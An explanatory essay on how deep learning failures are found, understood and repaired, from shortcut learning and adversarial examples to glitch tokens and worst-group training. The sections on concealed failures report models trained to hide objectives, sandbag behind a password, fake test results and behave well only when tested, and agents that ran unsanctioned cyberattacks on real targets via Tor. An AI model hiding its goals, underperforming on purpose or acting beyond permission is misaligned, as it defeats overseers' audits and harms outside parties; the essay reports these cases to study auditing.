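# Whether understanding mattered more for fixing deep learning failures than for finding them

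## What counts as finding, understanding, fixing and checking a failure?

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples. Developers set up a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and an algorithm tunes those numbers until the function's outputs fit the examples. Image recognition, machine translation and chatbots such as ChatGPT depend on this method. Neural networks also fail in ways their developers did not intend. Some image classifiers rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. An adversarial example is an input with a slight, often imperceptible change that can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help its developers trained it to refuse.

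People who work on neural networks disagree about how much it helps to know why one fails. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that standard evaluations detect failures but cannot explain their causes, and that explanations would point to better repairs. They also acknowledge a growing concern that interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, has had little practical effect. The disagreement is partly due to "debugging" covering several activities, since knowing why a network fails may matter a great deal for one of them and hardly at all for another.

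### How a network gets its behaviour

One invented example can illustrate all the terms. A courier company wants software that sorts photographs of parcels into damaged and intact. It collects 20,000 photographs, and its staff label each one. These labelled photographs are the training data. A neural network passes the pixels of a photograph through layers of simple arithmetic units, called neurons, and produces a score between 0 (intact) and 1 (damaged). Each connection between neurons has a weight, a number that sets the connection's strength. The weights are random at first, so the scores are useless.

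The loss is a formula for how wrong the scores are. If the staff labelled a parcel damaged and the network's score is 0.2, the loss on that photograph is high; at 0.95 it is close to zero. Training is a search for the weights w that make the average loss small:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i)

Here n is the number of photographs, x_i is one of them, y_i is its label, f_w(x_i) is the network's score and ℓ is the loss on that one photograph. Gradient descent carries out the search. For each weight it computes the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the average loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction:

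w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The constant η sets the step size. After many thousands of steps, the scores fit the labels well. Nearly the same procedure produces the first version of a chatbot, with the next word of a text as the label.

Nobody writes the parcel sorter a rule about dents or torn tape. In a conventional program, a patient programmer can trace a wrong output to a line of code and correct it. The parcel sorter runs the same multiplications and additions on every photograph, whether its answer is right or wrong, and the error lies in the weights. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022) says that humans can hardly debug behaviour that a model stores as weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, explains that general-purpose models have billions or trillions of adjustable numbers and spread information across many neurons,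 so researchers struggle to isolate the part responsible for any one behaviour.

People can also find a failure by understanding the code, without a test revealing it. The program that does the training is ordinary code and can contain ordinary bugs. One engineer interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) described a change to the training procedure that mistakenly swapped two variables. Training accuracy stayed high, but a colleague caught the mistake in code review. The engineer believed that only someone curiously reading the code would have found it.

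Most failures are not caused by such a line. They can occur even when the training code is perfect, because a loss captures only part of what the developers want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a language model that is trained to predict the next word, while the company wants a helpful and accurate product. The courier company has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its loss counts wrong scores on 20,000 photographs but has no term for whether a score depends on the damage.

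### Detection, repair and verification

Most of the damaged parcels in the company's photographs came from one depot, where the claims desk stuck an orange label on each parcel before photographing it. Some months after launch, a second depot begins putting orange labels on fragile goods. The network scores these intact parcels as damaged, and the company sends them back. *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) describes a similar failure, in which a network trained on horse photographs that all carry a company's watermark fails on horses without one.

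A failure mode is a repeatable way in which a trained model does something its developers did not want. A single returned parcel is an error, not a failure mode. Adebayo defines a "model bug" at the level of single errors, as any output that differs from the true answer by at least a tolerance τ that the user chooses. Detection means establishing that a failure mode exists and roughly which inputs or situations produce it. In the example, detection is complete when a depot manager goes through the returns and notices the orange labels.

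A repair is any change after which the failure occurs less often. Verification means showing that the repair works on cases that weren't used to make it. For the parcel sorter, that would mean testing the repaired network on photographs from a third depot, some with labels in other colours, and on parcels the old network got right, in case the repair has broken something.

Success at one of these steps does not guarantee success at the next. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) built a detector for wrong answers to school mathematics problems and had a language model retry each flagged answer. If a retry corrects a wrong answer at rate R and spoils a right one at rate D, and a share π of the flagged answers are wrong, the expected gain per flag is πR − (1 − π)D, which is positive only if π exceeds D/(R + D). The detector was good enough to be useful, with 87.6% of its flags correct,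 but retries repaired only 12.3% of wrong answers, and no policy that Hegde tried improved accuracy significantly. Even a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have rescued only an estimated 66 of 1,319 questions. The model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which is weak by current standards, and a retry changes one answer without changing the model. The numbers therefore will not carry over to repairs of whole failure modes, though the formula will.

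Repairing a failure is also separate from checking the repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports that industry has not adopted the repair methods academics publish. One reason is that some published evaluations used part of the test data to make the repair, so nobody can tell whether the network was repaired or had memorised the answers.

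### Grades of understanding and of repair

"Understanding a failure" can mean knowing any of three things, and they differ in how hard they are to come by.

The easiest level of understanding is knowing the trigger, here the orange label. Cause-level understanding is knowing which feature of the data, objective or architecture produces the failure. In the courier's case, orange labels and damage went together in the training photographs, and nothing in the loss favoured dents over labels as a cue. An engineer can know this without looking inside the network. Mechanism-level understanding is knowing which internal computations produce the failure. For example, a group of neurons in a middle layer might respond to orange rectangles and feed directly into the damage score. An engineer could test that by switching the group off and checking whether the scores of orange-labelled parcels fall while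 those of other parcels stay the same.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an explanation of this last kind for why the company's Claude models sometimes invent facts. A circuit that is on by default makes the model reply that it lacks the information to answer. A second feature suppresses that circuit when a familiar name appears. This can happen even if the model has no other information about the person, and the model then makes up an answer. To test this explanation, the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, a person unknown to the model, and it then quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess. The method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work.

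Detection, by definition, includes knowing what triggers a failure. In comparing how much understanding helped detection and how much it helped repair, "understanding" therefore has to mean knowledge of causes and mechanisms. Otherwise the answer would follow from the definitions alone.

Repairs also come in grades, according to where the change is made.

| Grade of repair | In the parcel sorter | Least knowledge that would do |
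|---|---|---|
| Outer filter or restriction | Send every photograph with an orange label to a human | The trigger |
| More or different data | Add intact parcels with orange labels and damaged ones without, then retrain | The trigger, or just a stock of failed cases |
| Changed objective or architecture | Minimise the loss at the worst-served depot instead of the average over all depots | That the average hides a badly served group |
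| Targeted internal edit | Cut the connections from the orange-sensitive neurons to the score | The mechanism, or a search that happens on the right weights |

The order does not reflect quality. The filter in the first row is a patch, a repair that blocks known instances of a failure but leaves its cause in place, so a third depot with blue labels could cause the failure again. Retraining can also be a patch if it only breaks the link between damage and the colour orange.

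Three of the four repairs in the right-hand column can go ahead with little understanding, which counts against the view that repair obviously requires it. So does a comparison by You and colleagues, who tested 16 repair methods under uniform conditions and sorted them by the presumed location of the fault: the data, particular layers or particular neurons. Methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole model, usually on extra or better-chosen data, did best at correcting errors and raising accuracy. No method achieved the best repair while also preserving robustness, fairness and the answers the old model got right.

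This evidence that understanding doesn't help fix failures is weaker than it looks. Most of the neuron-level methods rank weights by their statistical influence on the failed cases and then search for better values. These methods identify which weights to change without explaining what those weights do, so the study compared places to intervene but did not show whether an explanation would have helped.

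### The thesis and how to test it

The thesis is that understanding the cause or mechanism of deep learning failures helped researchers more in fixing them and checking the fixes than in finding them. This is a historical comparison, so a few failures predicted from theory, or a few fixes found by accident, would not refute it. The thesis would be doubtful if explanations had led researchers to new failures as often as to working fixes, or if routine retraining had worked as well as fixes based on understanding for all kinds of failure.

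Understanding the cause of a failure should be particularly useful for checking the repair. Adebayo calls a signal spurious when its correlation with the right answer varies widely between settings, and gives the example of a hospital tag on chest X-rays whose correlation with pneumonia is 0.8 at one hospital and zero at the next. Someone who knows that such a signal caused the failure knows to check the repair in settings where the correlation differs. They couldn't work this out from a drop in the error rate alone.

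Understanding "added" something to a step if the step would not have happened about as soon without the explanation. This counterfactual test is stricter than asking whether an explanation existed, or whether the engineers mentioned it afterwards. Orgad and colleagues similarly require useful interpretability to lead to decisions "that would not have been taken otherwise". In the courier company's case, understanding gets no credit for the detection, because the returned parcels would have piled up anyway. It gets no credit for the repair either if the company retrains every quarter on fresh photographs from all depots and that happens to cure the problem. It does get credit if somebody orders photographs of intact parcels with orange labels because they have worked out what the claims desk did.

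Real failures happen once, so the evidence on whether understanding helped fix them is usually indirect, such as whether the repair came before the explanation, or whether a team without the explanation made the same change. Ordinary software allows a direct experiment. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI repair agents on 300 real bug reports, both with and without a diagnosis, which was a short, ordered list of the conditions and data flows where failing runs of the program departed from passing ones. With the diagnosis, the share of bugs resolved rose from 48.5% to 70.9% when the underlying model was Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 31.2% to 56.1% when it was the open-weight model Qwen3.5.

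As a control, the agents were given a diagnosis of a different bug in the same project. They did about as well as with no diagnosis, so the gain did not come from having more text to read. Most of the gain disappeared when the agents received only the locations from the diagnosis, or its steps in random order. Access to the tests behind the diagnosis does not fully explain the gain either, since the agent that gained most could already run them.

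For the same failure, an explanation can raise the rate of successful repair by more than 20 percentage points. The experiment cannot settle the thesis, because its programs had lines of code to correct and a network's weights do not. It also did not measure detection, since every bug had already been found. Smytzek and colleagues point out that their diagnoses show where failing runs diverge but do not prove that one step causes the next.

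One difficulty in applying the test to neural networks is that some failures are harder to repair than others, however well anyone understands them. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) used a single method at Fujitsu to repair a classifier of car photographs. For front and rear views, they found settings that repaired some errors without breaking any correct answers in the same class. They found none for partly hidden cars, and they suspect this is because a car can be hidden in so many ways. If somebody had explained the first failure and not the second, the explanation would have looked effective when the real difference was the difficulty of the task. Fair comparisons use the same failure, as the software experiment did, or at least compare similar ones.

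The other difficulty is that some failures stay unrepaired even after somebody has explained them. Either understanding does not help with that failure, or the explanation was wrong or incomplete, and it is hard to tell which from the outside. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily an explanation can be wrong, using a hypothetical translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that pushes the Spanish output towards the masculine form could be responding to "doctor", which would be a bias that needs repair, or to "male", which would mean the neuron is working correctly. Those data cannot distinguish the two explanations, and an engineer who picks the wrong one will edit the wrong thing.

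This makes the thesis too easy to defend, because its defender can always say that a failed repair rested on a bad explanation. Lee and colleagues ask that explanations be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, which suggests a remedy. An explanation should correctly predict the model's behaviour on new inputs before anyone attempts the repair. If it does and the repair still fails, the failure counts against understanding.

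## How much understanding did it take to find the failures?

### Failures that showed in the outputs

Researchers found adversarial examples before anyone had an explanation for them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took accurate image classifiers and searched, image by image, for a tiny change that would produce a chosen wrong label. The search is training turned around, since Szegedy and colleagues kept the weights fixed and adjusted the pixels. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r that makes this sum as small as possible:

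c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the network's score for the wrong label rises, and the constant c sets the balance between the two. For every network and image they tried, they found a version that the network misclassified but people could hardly tell from the original. Random changes did far less harm. Handwritten digits with so much random noise that people could hardly read them still got the right label 51% of the time, while much smaller targeted changes reduced accuracy to zero.

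Researchers had usually assumed that a small enough change to a picture would not change its label. Szegedy and colleagues did not know why networks violated this assumption, and wrote that these blind spots were connected to the data in a non-obvious way. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with the first empirical observation of the phenomenon. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) offered an explanation a year later, too late to have sped up the discovery. Curiosity about how networks work may have sped it up, since Szegedy and colleagues' paper also investigates what individual neurons represent. The search also needed access to the weights, to calculate how each pixel affected the loss, but that calculation does not require knowing what the weights do.

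The pneumonia classifier is a less clear-cut case, because the people who found its failure already had a suspicion. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai. They tested it on new X-rays from both and from a third system, in Indiana. The AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, was 0.931 on the two training systems and 0.815 in Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise, since only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the drop was statistically significant.

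The explanation came afterwards. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a rule that ranked X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the combined test set. A second network correctly identified which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built new training sets that varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital. With equal rates, the network scored about the same on X-rays from the two training hospitals (0.739) as on those from Indiana (0.732). When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on X-rays from the training hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana.

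The researchers had started with a general worry that differences between hospitals could mislead a network, which gave them a reason to test it on outside data. That worry partly explains why they found the failure when they did. But it is much less than knowing the cause, and any hospital that had used the network and tracked its performance could have noticed the same shortfall. Even after showing that networks could recognise hospitals, the researchers did not know some of the cues the networks could use. Another of their networks separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones without error. They had to look through the images by hand to notice that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

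Jailbreaks require the least knowledge to find. An ordinary user can reword a forbidden request as a story or a role-play and can tell from the reply at once whether it worked. They can find a jailbreak by trial and error without knowing how the developers trained the model, though that knowledge might help them choose better wordings.

### Do explanations reveal a cue nobody suspects?

An explanation tool might have led Zech and colleagues to the scanners sooner. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether such tools can do this. They planted one of three cues in the training images for one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the bone-age data, for example, every X-ray of a child before puberty got the tag. They then added the cue to images that the network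 had put in other classes. If more than 85% of these moved to the cue's class, they counted the network as relying on the cue. A comparison network counted as sound only if fewer than 10% moved.

They tried three kinds of explanation. Heat maps mark the pixels that most affected an answer. A method called TCAV measures how much an answer depends on a concept the user defines, such as stripes. The third kind ranks training images by their influence on an answer.

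When the researchers knew what to look for, the heat maps highlighted the tag in networks that relied on it, but they also tended to give false alarms by highlighting it in networks that didn't. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but it missed the blur even when the researchers tested for it. When they gave TCAV only medically meaningful concepts, as someone unaware of the cue would, its results for networks that relied on the cue were statistically indistinguishable from its results for networks that didn't.

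Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants got a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | No warning: sound network | No warning: reliant network | Warning: sound network | Warning: reliant network |
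|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept method (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the TCAV users rejected the reliant network, and only when they had been warned. The explanations did help somewhat, since people who saw heat maps or TCAV results rated the reliant network a point lower than the sound one, though a lukewarm score falls short of detection. People who saw no explanation rated the two networks the same without a warning, and rated the reliant one a point higher with a warning.

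*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues. The experiments behind that conclusion also covered only image classifiers and a few methods available at the time. They do show that these tools were better at confirming suspected cues than at revealing unknown ones, which would make them more useful for checking whether a repair had removed a known cue than for finding a new one.

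### A failure found inside the network

Glitch tokens are the best example of a failure that people found by looking inside a network. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens and represents each one by a learned list of numbers called an embedding. In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were grouping the tokens of two older language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, by the similarity of their embeddings. The same odd strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", kept turning up near the centres of unrelated groups. When they asked a GPT-3 model to repeat these strings, it often produced evasions, insults or unrelated words. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) called this a previously undocumented failure mode. For their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), they gave GPT-J a few examples of the repeating task, and it then repeated all 100 ordinary words but only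 17 of 85 glitch tokens.

Without the embeddings, somebody would have had to type one of these strings by chance and notice that the reply was more than an ordinary mistake. Inspecting the network therefore brought the discovery forward, but understanding the network did not contribute at first. The researchers hypothesised that glitch tokens lie closest to the centre of all the embeddings. This held for GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, but the opposite was true for the largest GPT-2. They suggested only tentatively that these tokens had rarely or never appeared in the models' training.

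Land and Bartolo (2024) turned that suggestion into a detection method in *Fishing for Magikarp*. They explain that developers often choose a model's tokens using one collection of text and then train the model on another, in which some of those tokens hardly appear. In many models, the input embeddings of these rare tokens stay close to their small starting values during training or shrink towards zero. Sorting tokens by the size of their embeddings therefore gives a list of suspect tokens before anyone prompts the model.

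Land and Bartolo checked this on OLMo, an open language model. They wrote repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely to come next, and confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. They tested 49,575 tokens and confirmed 191. The 993 most suspicious tokens included 175 of those 191, while a random sample of 993 would have contained about four.

This is evidence against the thesis, because knowing the cause reduced the work of detection about fiftyfold while missing only 8% of the cases. It also let the researchers search many other models this way. However, the exhaustive test was also feasible, and they ran it. The explanation saved effort in finding further cases of a failure mode that Rumbelow and Watkins had already discovered.

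### Failures that a model conceals

A glitch token causes trouble for anyone who types it, but some failures are harder to find because the model hides them when asked. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers are scored and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a repeatable version with an AI investigator.

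Researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained them not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the investigator, questioned each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when its only tool was ordinary chat.

The most useful additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It drops the chat format and has the model continue a variety of raw text openings supplied by a second model. No tool that read or altered the models' internal activations did as well. On the models easiest to audit, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most strongly not to confess, they made the investigator slightly worse than with chat alone.

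Internal evidence helped in some cases. One model argued against AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up, and the investigator identified this in only 1 of 16 runs using chat. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits internal activations into more interpretable features, turned up features related to AI governance and raised the count to 8. But having a second model choose the first words of the model's replies raised it to 15 without any internal evidence. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

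Finding a hidden failure in these experiments thus depended more on varied prompting than on explaining the model. The best prompting methods still draw on general knowledge of how language models work, such as that a model may reveal in raw text what it hides in chat. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training, and that more capable investigators may get more out of the same tools. The second point matters because Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

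Examining internals worked better in a game about sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that probes, small classifiers that read a property from internal activations, were more effective than questioning the models. The probes also raised false alarms, and the auditors could not reliably tell sandbagging models from honest ones. Yet training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability in every sandbagging model. In this case, repair took less understanding than detection, the reverse of what the thesis predicts. However, these models had been built to underperform unless a prompt contained a password, and that kind of sandbagging may be unusually easy to undo.

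### Where testing stops finding failures

Anyone who has suitable inputs and can tell a good output from a bad one can find a failure that occurs often. Rare failures are harder to find. If a failure occurs on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure on one input in 10,000, 10,000 tests have a 37% chance of finding nothing, yet a chatbot that answers a million prompts a day would fail about 100 times. Understanding the cause can help testers choose inputs where p is high, as it did for glitch tokens.

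More tests help only if the failure is as common in testing as in use. A model that recognises when it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave well in every test and badly afterwards. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Finding a concealed failure takes evidence that the model does not control, which might come from its internals, unusual prompting, or records of what it did elsewhere.

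Testers also need some idea of what to test for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations before its release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned attack on other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a statement published on September 28, 2026, AISI said that information from earlier incidents was valuable for assessing models, and called spotting failures that had not occurred in earlier models "an urgent and open technical question".

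AISI had seen such a failure two months earlier. On July 28 its staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving their research systems through Tor, an anonymising network, CyberScoop reported. AISI then reviewed 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge and found 10 in which an AI agent had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet. In a statement quoted in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, the institute said the behaviour went to "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". AISI did not need to understand the agents to detect this failure, but it saw the first sign only after the agents had begun to act.

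## How were learned shortcuts repaired?

Zech and colleagues' network learned to recognise hospitals because this made its answers on the training X-rays more accurate. A smaller example shows how a shortcut like this lowers the loss. Suppose a developer has 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. In 950 of them, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. The other 50 show 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass.

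A classifier that uses only the background scores 95% overall and 0% on the exceptions. Another that uses only the animal's shape might score 90% on every combination of animal and background, because some animals are half hidden or facing away. Training minimises the average loss over all 1,000 photographs, so it favours the background. If the developer instead gives the four combinations equal weight, the background classifier gets two right and two wrong, and scores 50%. The shape classifier still scores 90%, so shape is now the better cue even though the photographs haven't changed.

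A real network can also use the background for the 950 usual photographs and memorise the 50 exceptions one by one. This reduces the training error to zero but doesn't help the network recognise a cow on sand in a new photograph.

### Rebalancing the groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds benchmark on this pattern. They pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, usually the matching one, and trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Networks given plain training, which minimises the average loss, averaged 97.3% accuracy. Their accuracy was 60.0% on the combination of bird and background they handled worst, a measure called worst-group accuracy.

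Their repair, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

min_w max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i)

Here g is one of the groups, n_g is the number of training images in it, and the other symbols mean the same as in the ordinary loss. The algorithm tracks each group's loss and gives more weight to groups with high loss.

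Group DRO worked poorly at first. Worst-group accuracy rose to 76.9% on Waterbirds but stayed at 41.1% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour. The networks had fitted nearly every training image, including those that broke the shortcut, so the worst group's training loss was already close to zero and the new objective had almost nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues responded by making memorisation harder, either with a heavier penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. With early stopping, Group DRO reached 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, while plain training with early stopping reached only 6.7% and 25.0%. They diagnosed the problem by comparing training and test accuracy for each group, without having to examine what the neurons computed.

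In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues got similar results by discarding data. They subsampled every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the Waterbirds images, and then trained as usual. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, against 87.1% for Group DRO in the same experiments. Averaged over four benchmarks, Group DRO was slightly better, at 80.5% to 78.8%, because it did much better on one collection of sentence pairs. Subsampling trained about seven times faster.

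Collecting more of the same kind of data therefore does little to fix a shortcut. In the animal example, 10,000 more photographs with the same mix of backgrounds would leave the background classifier at 95%. A few hundred photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass would help more, but the developer has to know to collect them.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether a network that relies on the background has learned anything about the birds. They took a network trained on Waterbirds and showed it birds on a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Another network, which had never seen a bird on the wrong background,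 scored 38.4% on the ordinary images and 94% on the grey ones. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds but relied too much on the background.

This suggested that a network could be repaired with little computation by retraining only its last layer, which combines the earlier layers' features into a score. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) later found that Group DRO's advantage over plain training also came largely from better weights in the last layer, not from better features.

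The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in three studies: Idrissi and colleagues (2021), Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), and Alavi (2026). In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi reran several repairs with the same optimiser. The table includes Just Train Twice, which trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong, treating them as likely exceptions to the shortcut.

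| Method | Group labels for training | Group labels for tuning | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | No | Only in the 2021 study | 85.5% | 74.9% | 74.1% |
| Just Train Twice | No | Yes | 85.6% | 86.7% | 80.6% |
| Equal-sized groups | Yes | Yes | 89.1% | 89.1% | not tested |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | On a small held-out set | Yes | not tested | 92.9% | 92.2% |

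The repairs lowered average accuracy somewhat, because the background predicts the label in most images. In the 2022 comparison, average accuracy was 98.1% with plain training and 94.2% with last-layer retraining. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes this trade-off as common and says the success of known repairs varies substantially between datasets and types of shortcut.

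### What the repairs had to know

Group DRO, subsampling and last-layer retraining all need images sorted by bird and background. Whoever sorts the images must already know that background correlates with the label in the training data. These methods therefore require cause-level understanding, but they don't require anyone to know which neurons respond to water.

Last-layer retraining is a partial exception, since it rests on a finding about the network's internals, that they already contain the right features. But researchers might have developed the procedure without that finding. Kirichenko and colleagues mention that Menon and colleagues, in a 2020 paper, had already retrained classifiers on part of the training data to correct errors on subgroups. Kirichenko and colleagues used held-out data instead, which worked significantly better, and added an explanation.

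The explanation also implies that the repair should fail if a network never learned the right features, because a new last layer cannot use features the network lacks. Alavi found such a case when testing a repair of his own, which edits the training images, for example by swapping backgrounds at random, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. One test used a network trained from scratch and small photographs of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts, including a colour tint and a border. Retraining the whole network on edited images gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%, while retraining only the last layer gave 19.0%. The gap was much smaller (98.2% and 95.7%) with a network first trained on a large general image collection and a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer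 and Seifert (2023) found that networks remained susceptible to shortcuts after last-layer retraining on medical data.

Idrissi and colleagues came close to directly testing how much knowing the cause helps. Reweighting the training data by group, which requires group labels, gave an average worst-group accuracy of 78.4% over the four benchmarks. Reweighting by class alone, which requires no knowledge of the shortcut, gave 76.2%. In both cases they chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation images labelled by group. When they used average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 percentage points for every method. The validation images contain the shortcut too, so a network that relies on it scores well on average.

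Knowing the cause thus helped researchers more in telling which candidate repairs had worked than in making them. This supports the part of the thesis about checking, and probably explains much of the 11-point gap between the 2021 result for plain training and the later ones. However, the researchers did not have to find the shortcuts themselves, because these benchmarks already identify them.

### Repairs without group labels

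Tuning with group labels is a problem for methods meant to work without them. Just Train Twice trains without group labels but uses them to choose its settings, and Kirichenko and colleagues report that virtually all methods in this literature also use them for tuning. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models and found a partial solution. Choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class, which requires only ordinary class labels, worked surprisingly well.

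*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports that its method, which uses no group labels in training or validation, had higher worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice. In Alavi's rerun, ShortcutProbe, a 2025 method that needs only class labels for validation, scored 85.6% on Waterbirds, about the same as Group DRO. On one version of Spawrious, another benchmark with misleading backgrounds, it scored 55.1%, the same as plain training.

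Every method needs some outside information. If all 1,000 animal photographs had the usual background, the labels would fit "grass" as well as "cow", and no algorithm could tell from the photographs which one the developer meant. Methods without group labels rely on an assumption, such as that the examples a network gets wrong early in training are the exceptions, or on knowledge from another source.

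That knowledge can come from an expert. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested a method that alters each image until the network changes its answer. The expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If only a watermark has changed, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. This method had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine tests. However, the "expert" was a second network trained on balanced data, which a developer with a real shortcut problem would not have. A human expert would have to judge the altered images by hand.

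Alavi used language models as the source of knowledge. One model captioned images that were difficult for the classifier and images that it got right with confidence, and another turned the differences into guesses about the shortcut. The system named the shortcut correctly on two datasets, but this was not enough without a reliable way to act on it. On Waterbirds, where the shortcut was the background, the repaired network scored 93.5% when the system could choose from a library of exact edits, better than any method with group labels. The score was 80.0% when the system had to generate the edits itself, because many of them failed to change the background. On CelebA, where the shortcut was gender, the repaired network scored 42.8%, compared with 44.8% for plain training.

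### Where data repairs fail

Rebalancing needs enough examples that break the shortcut. Delzer and Bender built a dataset of tissue images from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour, with nearly all the cancer images coming from one hospital. The 800 training images included only 8 of cancer from the other hospital and 8 of healthy tissue from the first. Worst-group accuracy was 9.2% before any repair, 23.0% after last-layer retraining and 53.9% after Group DRO, although both repairs used correct group labels. Last-layer retraining had to reuse training images, which probably limited its accuracy. Each small group had only two validation images, so tuning was unreliable.

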